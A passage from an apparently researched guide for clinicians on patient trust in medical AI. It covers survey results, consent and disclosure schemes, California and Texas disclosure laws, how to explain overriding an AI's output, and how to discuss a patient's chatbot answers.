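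Bad experiences with medical care can lead patients to distrust AI or to prefer it. Bracic and colleagues cite work by Lee and Rich, focused on Black patients, that linked mistrust of medicine to mistrust of medical AI. A patient whose doctors have dismissed her pain may expect an AI trained on medical records to dismiss it too. But Bracic and colleagues also cite Frank and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer an AI diagnosis if they trusted AI and believed clinicians would overlook what was unique about them. In a West Health-Gallup poll described by DHInsights, 21% of people who used AI for health information said a provider had dismissed or ignored them.

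A patient who prefers a chatbot to her doctor may therefore be judging the doctor more than the chatbot. An appointment in which the doctor listens might change her preference, but better accuracy figures for the hospital's software would not help much.

Godinho Nascimento and colleagues found that some people trust an AI tool because they trust the organisation behind it, such as Britain's National Health Service. Such trust may help less in the US, where patients have little trust in health systems to use AI responsibly and protect them from harm, according to recent research cited by Bracic and colleagues.

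### How many patients accept AI

The West Health-Gallup Center surveyed 5,330 US adults and 1,007 clinicians, and released the results in November 2026. Among the public, 56% would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could change or override them, but only 9% would be without a doctor's review (Thompson, 2026, *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*).

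In the same survey, 53% of respondents were comfortable with AI making decisions when reviewing images such as X-rays, as long as a doctor could override it, and 52% were comfortable with a doctor deciding with some help from AI. For medication decisions, the figures were 49% and 45%. With no doctor involved, comfort fell to 13% for images and 11% for medication.

People thus made little distinction between an AI that decides under a doctor's supervision and a doctor who decides with AI's help. In practice the two can be very different, because a doctor who can override the AI may still approve its output after only a glance.

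Most patients (56%) were comfortable with AI decisions a doctor could override, but only 36% of clinicians thought that most of their patients would be. Thompson describes a 20-point gap between patients and doctors, but the subtraction means little because the first figure is a share of patients and the second is a share of clinicians. Some of the clinicians who didn't expect most of their patients to be comfortable may still have been right, since their patients can differ from the national average.

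A Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026 had a less favorable result. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60% would be uncomfortable if their own doctor used AI for things like diagnosis and treatment, while 30% would be comfortable.

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. Gallup told people that a doctor could override the AI, while Pew did not mention this in its question on comfort. When Pew asked separately about AI making diagnoses, 47% were open to it with a final human review, 3% were open to it without one, and 41% wanted AI to play no part. Half of respondents were therefore open to AI diagnosis in some form, which is much closer to Gallup's 56%. However, people can be open to AI diagnosis without being comfortable with it.

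### Differences between social groups

Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) gives, by group, the answers to the question on comfort. Most of the remaining respondents were unsure.

| Group | Comfortable | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Upper income | 43% | 49% |
| Lower income | 22% | 65% |
| Postgraduate degree | 41% | 53% |
| High school or less | 25% | 62% |
| Men | 36% | 54% |
| Women | 24% | 65% |
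| Aged 65 or over | 34% | 57% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 23% | 68% |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 39% | 54% |
| White | 31% | 59% |
| Black | 30% | 57% |
| Hispanic | 24% | 64% |

Income makes the biggest difference, with a 21-point gap between the top and bottom groups. The survey does not explain why, but poorer patients may expect AI to replace their time with a doctor, while richer ones expect it to add to that time. This pattern complicates plans to use AI where doctors are scarce, because many people in those places have low incomes. Bracic and colleagues note that a strong preference for having a clinician present limits how far AI can extend care there.

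Adults under 30 are the age group least comfortable with AI in their care, although they grew up with digital technology. This conflicts with the idea that familiarity increases trust, which appears in five of the 41 papers in the scoping review. Yam and colleagues found that 45% of adults under 30 expected AI to make patients' health worse, up from 29% in 2022.

Black and white adults were about equally comfortable with AI, which may seem surprising given the research on medical mistrust. But since 2022, the share who expect AI to worsen health outcomes has risen by 12 percentage points among Black adults and 11 among Hispanic adults. Researchers who ask only about comfort can miss a change like this.

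Women in the rash experiment trusted visits involving AI less than men did, but both sexes responded to accuracy, clinicians and approvals in the same way. This suggests that women do not need a different kind of reassurance. Other characteristics may matter more. Zhu et al. (2026) found that information about an AI tool affected trust differently depending on the patient's characteristics.

Handler, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Your doctor may already be using AI*, suggest that AI in healthcare may not divide Americans along the usual lines. In Pew's figures, more people were uncomfortable than comfortable with it in every group, though the level of discomfort varied. A clinician therefore cannot tell what a patient thinks of AI from their income or age, and it is quicker to ask.

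### What patients say and what they do

These surveys all measure what people say they would accept, which can differ greatly from what they do. In a January 2026 poll of 1,007 US adults by Ohio State University's medical center, 42% were open to AI in their healthcare, down from 52% in 2024 (Lindell, 2026, *Patients Are Becoming Less Open to AI in Healthcare*). Yet 51% had used AI to help make important health decisions without consulting a medical professional.

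People may object to a hospital using AI on them and still be happy to use it themselves. Even those who say they prefer a doctor may use AI because they have no better option. DHInsights reports that 42% of AI users in the earlier Gallup poll wanted help outside normal hours, and 27% did not want to pay for an appointment.

Patients also cannot act on a preference about AI in their care if they do not know it is being used. In the Pew survey, 46% did not know whether AI had ever played a part in their care, according to CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims*.

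It is unclear whether public opinion of AI in health care is improving or worsening. Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, describes the patients Gallup polled as becoming more comfortable with AI, while the Ohio State poll found people becoming less open to it. The two polls asked different questions, so both could be right.

### Calibrated trust instead of more trust

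There is a good argument for trying to raise patients' trust in AI. Bracic and colleagues warn that patients who distrust it may refuse useful new services, or even avoid their current care once it includes AI. They also cite evidence linking trust in health care to patients' satisfaction and involvement in decisions.

But a hospital that only wanted more trust could put a clinician in the room and give her no time to check the AI's output. That could reassure many patients without making care any safer. In the rash experiment, a clinician's presence was about as persuasive as improving the AI from worse than a GP to GP level.

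The promise that a doctor can override the AI protects patients only if the doctor notices when the AI is wrong. In the CORA study, physicians who had started with the right answer gave it up in about a third of the cases where the AI's answer was wrong. In the Gallup survey, 89% of clinicians had used AI for work in the past year, but only 20% had received any formal training in it. Even with training, clinicians may still miss the AI's errors.

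In the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*, Nicholson Price, a law professor who co-wrote the rash study, warns health systems not to assume that clinicians will have the training, time or skill to oversee AI at each appointment, or that a clinician will be available at all. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that California has enacted a law requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when using clinical AI tools. The law may protect doctors who disagree with the software, but it does not improve their ability to spot its errors.

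More trust in AI helps some patients and harms others. With the qXR software, for example, expert reviewers confirmed marks for fluid around the lung far more often than marks for an enlarged hilum. A patient who distrusts AI might refuse a follow-up test he needs for fluid, while one who trusts it completely might insist on a CT scan for a hilum mark that his radiologist has good reason to dismiss.

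Patients seem able to adjust their trust somewhat to a tool's accuracy, since participants in the rash experiment trusted the AI more when they read that it was more accurate. But real patients cannot test a tool's accuracy, and they may not be able to judge their doctor's either. Bracic and colleagues note that trust in physicians is associated with how empathetic and communicative they seem, rather than directly with their competence. A patient could therefore come to trust an inaccurate tool because their doctor is kind.

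Patients might more realistically leave the judgement to their doctor and hospital. Most already do this with blood tests and scanners, and it is reasonable as long as the hospital checks how well its tools work and the doctor knows the results. Patients then need to know only what affects their decisions, such as whether this kind of warning is often wrong and who has checked it.

For the man with the nodule, calibrated trust means trusting the radiologist more and the chatbot less. He has good reason to believe the radiologist because she compared two scans taken four years apart. The software's mark was a reason to look closely, and she did. The chatbot was right that a suspicious nodule can mean cancer, but it couldn't tell him whether his own was suspicious because it didn't have either scan.

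## Telling a patient about AI and about a disagreement with it

The radiologist's report mentions the software's warning, so the man with the nodule knows that the software flagged it. Unless someone tells them, most other patients may never learn that software read their scan, scored their risk or drafted a letter to them. Clinicians disagree about whether patients need to know.

### How much patients want to hear

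Patients usually say they want to know about AI's role in their care. According to EMARKETER, 80% of people in a 2024 Deloitte survey wanted their doctor to tell them how AI contributes to decisions about their care. In online focus groups with 42 US patients, 28 considered it important to be told about every use of AI in their care (Stroud, Minteer and colleagues, 2025, *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*).

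Most of their questions were practical. They asked what a tool was for, who made it, whether its developers had tested it on people like them, who would check its output and what it would cost. One wanted to know whom to contact if something went wrong. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a patient said he would prefer to know about the AI because he could then tell that it had influenced his physician's opinion. AARP, which represents older Americans, wants patients to have plain-language information about who is accountable and any right to opt out.

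Other patients in these studies saw no need to be told about AI. Another man in the prostate study compared his doctor to a plumber, whose tools he never asks about. A patient in *Patients', clinicians' and developers' perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence* only wanted to hear whether the result was good or bad. Some of Stroud's participants worried that telling people about minor AI findings would frighten them needlessly.

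Telling patients about every use of AI would also take time. Thompson reports that in the Gallup survey of clinicians, 53% of primary care doctors had used AI to review test results or images and 50% had used it to write notes. Explaining each use could take up much of a short appointment. The physicians in *Physician Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Therapeutic Relationship* considered openness essential to trust but wanted to decide for themselves when and how to bring AI up.

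Telling patients about AI can also lower their trust in the doctor. Patient Care's *Study Sheds Light on Public Perception of Physicians Who Use AI* reports an experiment in which people rated a physician they had only read about. Their willingness to book an appointment averaged 3.61 points in the control group, 3.32 if the physician used AI for administration and 3.16 if she used it for diagnosis. The researchers called the effects relatively small. *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust* also found distrust when people knew that a doctor used AI, even if it only supported her decision.

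Many patients want to know whether AI was used in their care, and some will think less of the doctor once they do. Keeping quiet is still a poor choice, because patients may find out anyway from a report or a bill and will then have a better reason to distrust the doctor. The risk of losing a patient's respect is a good reason to explain what the AI did instead of only saying that it was used.

*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which members of the German public imagined being patients in four eye consultations. In the first, with 489 people, trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.37 out of 7 when the AI only highlighted features in images of the retina, and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. The second, with 570 people, found the same gap when the doctor looked at the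 images and the AI's suggestion together, but not when she assessed the images herself first. Many participants worried that a wrong suggestion would sway her.

Neither experiment found a clear effect on people's willingness to follow the doctor's advice, so the loss of trust may not change what patients do. Still, a doctor who formed her own view before looking at the AI's output has a reason to say so. epocrates' *Patient trust in AI-supported care depends on context, clinician control* (2026) similarly advises clinicians that patients may be more comfortable when they understand what the AI does and how it helps, and when the clinician remains responsible.

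### Notice, assent and consent

Clinicians can match how much they tell a patient to the risk. Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, interviewed 20 members of patient and family advisory councils at nine hospital sites in one US network. In a survey before the interviews, council members agreed that all patients should be informed about AI in their care (4.48 out of 5 on average) but were neutral about a right to opt out (3.33). The researchers proposed three levels of communication.

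| Level | What the patient gets | What the patient has to do | Suitable AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A written notice, such as a page on the hospital's website | Nothing | Low risk: very reliable, with well-protected data |
| Assent | A spoken or written notice before the clinician uses the AI | Agree to it | Medium risk, such as a tool that records the consultation and drafts the notes |
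| Informed consent | A discussion of risks, benefits and alternatives | Consent or refuse | High risk: less reliable, acting autonomously, or likely to cause automation bias |

The level of consent needed also depends on what happens if the patient refuses. A patient who refuses a note-writing tool loses little, because the doctor can write the notes herself, so assent is enough. A patient with depression who refuses a chatbot proven to make therapy work better may recover less well. Stein and colleagues would therefore have the clinician hold a full consent discussion about the chatbot, even though both tools are medium-risk.

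A tool can count as high risk under this scheme even when a doctor formally makes every decision. If doctors tend to accept its output without checking, its output in effect determines the decision, and the patient should have the chance to refuse. To apply this rule, a hospital would need to know how often its staff follow wrong outputs, and probably few hospitals have measured this. Each hospital sets its own thresholds, so two hospitals could put the same nodule detector on different levels.

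Disclosure is also easy to do badly. A notice on a website informs only the patients who look for it. The council members wanted to hear about AI early, well before an emergency, and in several formats.

This evidence is thin for a scheme that would cover every patient. Of the 21 people who took the survey, 20 were white, 17 had at least a bachelor's degree, and all had volunteered to advise a hospital. The researchers used the interviews to design the three levels but did not test them in a clinic.

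### Disclosure laws in California and Texas

Some US states set a legal minimum for what patients must be told about AI. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, covers messages about a patient's clinical information that a health provider produces with generative AI. Each message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human, unless a licensed clinician has read and reviewed it.

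Texas law covers more of what happens in the consulting room. Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. House Bill 149, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose AI used in a health service or treatment no later than the day the service begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency.

These are the rules as the two states enacted them, and none of the three laws specifically requires a clinician to tell a patient that she disagreed with the AI. Legislatures are changing AI law quickly, so she should check the current text with her employer or licensing board.

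### Whether to mention an override

Stein and colleagues think a doctor usually doesn't have to tell a patient that she overrode an AI. On their account, patients have already left the final judgement to the doctor, so overriding the AI is part of the oversight they expect. Doctors reconcile conflicting scans, blood tests and specialist opinions every day without telling the patient about each conflict. The patient should know that AI plays a part in their care, but not necessarily how the doctor judged each output.

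The interviews support only part of this. Participants wanted the doctor to make the final decision, but they also asked for standard procedures for handling disagreements between clinicians and AI. In the focus groups, 31 of the 42 patients thought it was important for clinicians to explain how they had reached a decision based on an AI result.

The argument is also in tension with another in the same paper. Some ethicists say doctors need not disclose AI at all, because consulting it is like consulting a colleague. Stein and colleagues reply that AI is different because it is harder to explain, its benefits are less consistently proven, and it usually prompts the doctor to act unasked. If those differences are reasons to tell patients about AI, they are also reasons to be careful about treating its disagreement as just another conflicting test.

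Their position makes sense for trivial overrides. A patient doesn't need to hear that the software mistook a blood vessel for a nodule. But a clinician should probably mention an override if the patient is likely to see the AI output, if it recommended a test or treatment that a reasonable patient might want, or if the decision was close. The man with the nodule has already read about the software's warning, and he expects a biopsy. If the clinician said nothing, the chatbot's explanation would be the only one he had.

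### Recommending less than the AI

The man's radiologist reported a less serious result than the AI did, and patients seem to find this kind of override hardest to accept. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025) asked 1,606 US adults to imagine having a CT scan to screen for lung cancer. Each read the results in an electronic record and a transcript of a follow-up conversation.

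The researchers randomly assigned participants to four versions of the results. In one, a radiologist working alone found a 7 mm nodule, put the risk of cancer at 1–2% and recommended another scan in six months. In another, an AI and the radiologist both reached that conclusion. In the undercall version, the AI measured the nodule at 9 mm, put the risk at 5–15% and recommended an immediate PET-CT, a more detailed scan, while the radiologist still measured 7 mm and recommended a scan in six months. The overcall version swapped the two opinions, with the radiologist recommending the immediate PET-CT and the AI recommending the later scan.

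| | Radiologist only | AI agreed | Radiologist overcalled AI | Radiologist undercalled AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's recommendation | Wait six months | Wait six months | Scan now | Wait six months |
| Agreement with the recommendation (1 to 6) | 4.57 | 4.55 | 4.63 | 4.01 |
| Chose the recommended follow-up | 63.0% | 63.3% | 64.5% | 47.9% |
| Would recommend the radiologist (1 to 10) | 7.24 | 7.40 | 7.43 | 6.47 |
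| Rating of the radiologist (1 to 10) | 7.45 | 7.55 | 7.58 | 6.82 |

The undercalling radiologist did worse on every measure than the other three, who did about equally well. She gave the same advice as the radiologist who worked alone, except that participants knew an AI had recommended doing more. That one difference reduced the share who would wait from 63% to 48%. Agreement from the AI did not improve a radiologist's results.

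Even when the radiologist and the AI both said to wait, 37% of people wanted the immediate scan. That rose to 52% when only the AI recommended it and 64% when only the radiologist did. People still seemed to give the radiologist's opinion more weight than the AI's, but they found it hard to ignore a warning about cancer from either one.

Participants' general attitudes to medicine also mattered. The researchers asked each person whether they leaned towards waiting or taking action, and towards doing only what is necessary or everything possible. They classed 650 as maximizers (who tend to want more medical care), 302 as minimizers (who prefer less) and the other 654 as neutral.

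Compared with neutral participants, maximizers agreed 0.82 points more with the radiologist who overcalled the AI and 0.47 points less with the one who undercalled it. Minimizers agreed 0.43 points less than neutral participants with the overcalling radiologist. They agreed only 0.14 points more with the undercalling one, a difference that could be due to chance, even though that radiologist spared them a scan.

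Madanay and colleagues offer two explanations. Minimizers may have thought the AI was more accurate than the radiologist and deferred to it in both cases, which would be a patient's version of automation bias. Alternatively, the mention of cancer may have frightened them into wanting more testing than they usually would. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Real patients might react more or less strongly than the participants, who were members of the public. People at high risk of lung cancer might find an undercall harder to accept. But the written results gave two opinions without saying why they differed or how accurate either party was. The man with the nodule can hear the radiologist's reason, which might make his reaction milder. Most of the patients in the focus groups said they would not think less of a physician who disagreed with AI, and one found the idea reassuring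 as long as the explanation was logical. However, they were discussing a hypothetical physician, not reading a result about their own lungs.

### When the AI gives the second opinion

Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* describes an experiment, led by the university's researchers, on what happens when a doctor asks for an AI's opinion in front of the patient. In the experiment, 135 US adults had a short online therapy session about stress with "Dr. Alex", who concluded that cognitive behavioral therapy would suit them. Dr. Alex then offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed.

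Dr. Alex was an LLM that the researchers had instructed to play a doctor, because they could not expect human doctors to give every participant the same consultation. This limits what the results can show about human doctors, especially because the effects of both agreement and disagreement depended on how human Dr. Alex seemed to the participant.

The abstract of *When AI Disagrees* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that disagreement between the doctor and the AI made the medical question seem more uncertain, which reduced trust in the doctor. Disagreement raised uncertainty most among people who believed that machines are more accurate and objective than humans. Agreement made the recommendation more credible but also made the doctor seem lazier. The university's account links laziness to disagreement instead, but the abstract is the safer source.

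The researchers' advice on wording differs. Cheng Chen suggests that a doctor could mention the disagreement indirectly, by saying that one of her tools has highlighted some points worth exploring together. S. Shyam Sundar recommends drawing attention to the disagreement and explaining why it might have arisen. The indirect version may be kinder when the doctor is undecided and does want to explore. But if she has already overridden the AI, it hides that, and the man with the nodule would notice because he has read the report. Penn State does not describe a test of either wording.

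### A sequence for explaining an override

The steps below put the evidence into an order that a clinician could follow in a few minutes. No trial has tested this sequence or the sample wording that follows it. Madanay and colleagues call for research on how radiologists should communicate disagreements with AI.

1. State the recommendation.
2. Say that the AI output differed.
3. Give the clinical reason for departing from it.
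4. Say how certain the decision is.
5. Agree on what would change the plan.
6. Offer a second opinion.

The clinician gives the recommendation first so that the patient doesn't hear two opinions and wonder which one applies to him. The reason should be a fact about his case where possible, because he can't evaluate a claim like "I have more experience than the software." In the fifth step, the clinician offers a plan with conditions instead of just refusing to test.

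A second opinion is worth offering before the patient asks, because some patients will seek one anyway, as a few of Stroud's participants said. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, patients whose AI answer differed from their physician's rarely sided with the AI. Most asked for an explanation or saw another physician.

In the invented conversation below, his family doctor has read the radiologist's report and phoned her to check the reason.

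> "You don't need a biopsy or another scan for this nodule," the doctor says. "The hospital's software marked it as suspicious, and the radiologist disagreed. She compared it with your scan from four years ago, which the software didn't have. The nodule is still the same size, and a cancer would normally have grown." The patient asks if that is certain. "Not completely," the doctor says. "A scan can't rule out cancer altogether, but it's very unlikely in a nodule this small that hasn't changed in four years. I'd want to look again if you coughed up blood or lost weight without trying. I can also ask a second radiologist to compare the two scans. We still don't know what's causing your cough, so I'd like to talk about that next."

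The doctor avoids calling the software's mark a mistake or telling the patient to ignore computers, because either could make him distrust a correct warning later. She also returns to his cough, because he came in about it and may otherwise hear only that nobody is going to do anything.

Suppose the patient wants every available test and says he would rather have the biopsy and be safe. If the doctor just repeats the radiologist's reason, he may think she hasn't taken him seriously. She could ask what worries him most, then explain what the biopsy involves.

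> "A biopsy means putting a needle into your lung, and sometimes that makes the lung collapse. I'd accept that risk if the nodule were growing. Let me show you the two scans side by side, and I'll ask for the second reading today."

This gives him more checking without the danger of the procedure. If he still wants another scan after the second reading, the doctor can discuss its benefits and harms with him and the radiologist. She doesn't have to order the scan just because the software gave a warning.

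A man who dislikes medical care might say, "Good, so I can forget about it." The doctor has less to defend to this patient, but the patient may ignore an important symptom.

> "You can stop worrying about the nodule, but please don't ignore the cough. If it hasn't gone in three weeks, or you see any blood, call me. Does the software's warning still bother you?"

She asks the last question because the minimizers in the lung-screening experiment did not clearly favor the radiologist who recommended less than the AI did. A patient who usually avoids tests may still be frightened by a computer's warning and too embarrassed to admit it. If the doctor doesn't know which kind of patient he is, she can ask, as the researchers did, whether he generally prefers to wait and see or to take action.

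The same steps apply, with a different emphasis, when the clinician suspects a problem that the software did not flag. Suppose the software had classified the nodule as harmless and the radiologist wanted another scan. A patient who prefers less care may think the radiologist is being overcautious, so the radiologist should explain what she saw that worried her and what the scan could rule out.

The family doctor can only have these conversations if she knows why the radiologist overrode the software. The radiologist can put the reason in the report, where the patient will read it too. For example, the radiologist could write, "AI software marked this nodule as suspicious. The nodule has not changed since the scan four years ago, which the software did not analyse. It is benign." This gives the patient an answer before he asks a chatbot.

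### Being truthful about an opaque tool

Eventually a patient will ask why the AI gave the result it did. Often nobody knows, because many AI systems are black boxes, meaning that even their developers can't trace how a particular input led to a particular output.

Health Education England's *Interface with patients*, a chapter of a report for the National Health Service (NHS), says that patients should still be able to get an explanation of how their clinician reached a decision. A clinician can give one without explaining how the software works. The radiologist can explain why she called the nodule benign even though she can't explain why the software marked it.

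The chapter also says that clinicians should be able to describe how much AI is involved in a patient's care and what checks are in place. It warns that clinicians who can't explain a tool's limits, benefits and risks may weaken the patient's role in the decision. Its advice draws on interviews, and the page was last reviewed in April 2023, before most of today's clinical AI existed. The basic point still holds, because newer models are no easier to explain.

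A doctor can truthfully say what information the tool had and lacked, what it produced and who checked the result. If the patient asks why it marked the nodule, the doctor can say, "I don't know. The program gives me a mark but no reasons." She shouldn't invent a plausible reason, such as the nodule's ragged edge. The same applies to Sundar's example of how to explain a disagreement with the AI, which is that its data came mostly from white people in Western countries and the patient is from elsewhere. That explanation is useful if the doctor knows it is true of this tool, but if she is guessing, she is making an excuse for her own decision.

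Stein and colleagues point out that most physicians couldn't explain exactly how a CT scanner works, yet they rely on it because it is reliable. A doctor can make this comparison to a patient only if she knows how reliable the AI is. The patient would then learn more from the AI's track record than from an explanation of neural networks. For instance, a radiologist dismissing one of qXR's marks for an enlarged hilum could say, "In a large trial, experts reviewed marks like this one that the person reading the X-ray had disagreed with. They agreed with the AI on about 6 in every 100."

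Health Education England expects people to need different levels of detail. One patient may be satisfied to hear that a radiologist checked the software's mark against an old scan, while another may want the error rate and the manufacturer's name. The doctor can start with the short answer and ask whether the patient would like more. If the patient asks how often the tool is right at this hospital and nobody has measured it, the doctor should say so.

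## Responding to a patient who brings a chatbot's answer

A doctor can ask her hospital about its software, but she knows much less about a chatbot that a patient consulted. She did not choose it, has not seen what he typed, and often does not know that he used one.

### How many patients ask, and when

About a third of US adults ask AI about their health. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had done so in the past year. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* puts the figure at 34% in June. In KFF's May poll (2026), 29% of adults said they used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

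Many patients consult AI before or after appointments. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, describe a West Health-Gallup survey of about 5,500 people, conducted in late 2025 and published in April 2026. Among those who had asked AI about health in the previous 30 days, 59% used it for research before seeing a doctor and 56% used it afterwards. PBS reports that Rakesia Wilson, a 39-year-old from Alabama, used AI to understand her lab results after seeing an endocrinologist. So a doctor may have to respond to a chatbot's answer when the patient arrives, and again after the patient goes home and checks what the doctor said.

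In KFF's first poll, 41% of people who used AI for health had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or doctors' notes, and 65% of those who had were worried about its privacy. For 28% of users, a major reason for asking AI was that they received test results before they could discuss them, as happened to the man with the lung nodule.

Of the people who asked AI about their physical health, 58% later followed up with a doctor or other provider. For mental health, 42% did. Not following up is probably harmless in many cases, since somebody who looks up a cold does not need an appointment. More worryingly, 14% of recent users in the Gallup survey skipped a visit because of what the AI told them. Raynes and Maese project this to 14 million adults, which looks too high. Only a quarter of adults in their survey, or about 67 million people, had ever asked AI about health, and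 14% of that is about 9 million.

### Why some patients keep quiet about it

Particle News' *One Third of US Adults Now Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports that 23% of patients surveyed by Zocdoc, an appointment-booking company, had hidden their AI use and another 24% would do so, most often to avoid feeling judged. Zocdoc makes money when people see doctors, so these numbers are best treated as a rough guide.

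Independent polls make the motive plausible. KFF found that 36% of users had turned to AI largely because they felt more comfortable looking up health topics in private. In the Pew survey, 18% of all adults used chatbots for topics they were uncomfortable talking about. A man who asked a chatbot about impotence, for example, has to admit both the problem and his use of the chatbot to his doctor.

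Patients may have some reason to expect that clinicians won't welcome a chatbot's answer. In the Zocdoc survey, 83% of clinicians had needed to correct AI-generated errors, and 63% said this made appointments longer. But chatbot use can take up more time when patients hide it. Suppose a patient stops his blood pressure tablets on a chatbot's advice and does not mention it. The doctor sees a high reading, assumes the tablets are too weak and doubles the dose.

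### How a fluent explanation persuades

Patients who do mention the chatbot may be very sure of its answer. Columbia DBMI calls someone who has read a polished explanation of a wrong diagnosis and believes it the "persuasively misinformed patient". The phrase describes the results of a study led by Orson Xu, which Nature Medicine published in August 2026. In the study's preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians with AI that diagnoses skin conditions from photographs.

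Each layperson looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. They judged every photograph with and without the AI, which diagnosed ten correctly and two incorrectly. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four versions of the AI. All four gave a diagnosis, and three also explained it, one with a heatmap, one with similar photographs and one with a few sentences from an LLM.

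The AI raised laypeople's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8% overall. The table splits the change, in percentage points, by whether the AI was right.

| What the AI showed | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With an LLM's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

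The LLM's explanations had the largest effect both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so they made people follow the AI more without helping them spot its mistakes. They described ambiguous features as textbook signs, but rarely included invented ones. One explanation supported a false diagnosis of melanoma on the grounds that the two halves of the mole did not match. That claim will seem true to a layperson who checks it against a slightly lopsided mole.

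On average, people still gained from the explanations, because this AI was usually right. They gained 13.4 points on the ten photographs it got right and lost 21.1 on the two it got wrong, for an average gain of 7.7 points, against 4.8 with the bare diagnosis. If people reacted in the same way to a worse AI, the explanation would be no better than the bare diagnosis once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. That threshold is rough, because the extra harm from the LLM's explanations over the bare diagnosis was only just statistically significant. A patient also cannot tell from the average whether the AI is right about his own mole.

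Physicians did a harder task, naming the disease from a photograph. Wrong advice barely affected their accuracy, but they had little accuracy to lose, since they had named the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases without AI. There is better evidence that experience protects against wrong advice: 320 medical students did the same task and deferred to the AI more than the physicians did. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians use an explanation to test a diagnosis they already have in mind, while laypeople use it to form one. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing, and that those with an LLM's help were more confident in their wrong answers.

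None of the photographs showed the participants' own skin, and people may be more careful, or more frightened, when the mole is theirs. The instructions given to the LLM may also have made its answers sound more confident than usual.

In an MIT study, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a telemedicine site, and collected the replies of the site's doctors. They had GPT-3, an early LLM, answer the same questions, and four physicians graded its replies for accuracy. In one experiment, 98 people guessed who had written each reply and were right about half the time, no better than chance. In another, 96 people rated the replies without knowing the source. They judged 95% of the accurate AI replies to be valid, 87% of the inaccurate ones and 81% of the doctors'.

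Only the difference between the accurate AI replies and the doctors' replies was statistically significant. People trusted inaccurate AI answers about as much as doctors' answers, which is still a problem, but the study does not show that they trusted the AI answers more. The inaccurate group also included replies that physicians had mostly marked "maybe" instead of "no". The doctors' replies were short forum posts, at least one of them full of typos, so they poorly represent how a doctor talks to her own patient.

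### Misperceptions in both directions

Some patients believe too much of what a chatbot tells them, and others believe too little. The table lists common mistakes of both kinds, with corrections clinicians could put into their own words.

| What the patient may believe | Correction |
|---|---|
| The chatbot knows my medical record. | It has what you typed or uploaded. Some newer health products can connect to records, but even those may lack the scan or letter that matters. |
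| It doesn't matter how I word the question. | A different wording, or one more symptom, can change the answer. |
| A confident, detailed answer is an accurate one. | Chatbots write right and wrong answers in the same fluent style. |
| A doctor who disagrees with it has not kept up. | She may have examined you or know something the chatbot was never told. If the dispute is about a guideline, we can look at the current one. |
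| AI is always worse than a doctor. | It does some tasks as well as doctors or better, so a warning from it deserves a check. |
| It was wrong once, so it is useless. | One mistake tells you little about how it does on other questions. |

The first two mistakes seem to be common, although the numbers come from another commercial survey, by Talker Research. Sostav's *60% пользователей доверяют советам чат-ботов больше, чем врачам*, a Russian article about the survey, reports that 22% of Americans who used AI for health thought it took their medical history into account even if they hadn't provided it. Nearly 80% did not know that the wording of a question affects the answer.

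Patients are sometimes right that a doctor has not kept up. It is better for the doctor to ask what the chatbot based its claim on and open the source than to cite her years of practice, which don't prove that she has read this year's guideline. Neither she nor the patient should rely on a citation alone, since physicians in the CORA study often gave up right answers when a wrong one came with a passage that seemed to support it.

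Patients who think that AI is always worse than a doctor rarely bring its answers to an appointment, so doctors can easily miss their mistake. A doctor who jokes about chatbots may encourage this belief. It does harm when such a patient later ignores a chatbot's correct warning to seek help.

### The conversation, step by step

The following order suits most consultations, though no trial has tested it.

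1. Ask without judgement: "A lot of people look things up with AI before they come in. Did you, and what did you find?"
2. Read the patient's question as well as the chatbot's answer.
3. Find out what he is afraid of.
4. Credit what the chatbot got right.
5. Show what it was missing.
6. Check the disputed point together.
7. Agree on a plan.

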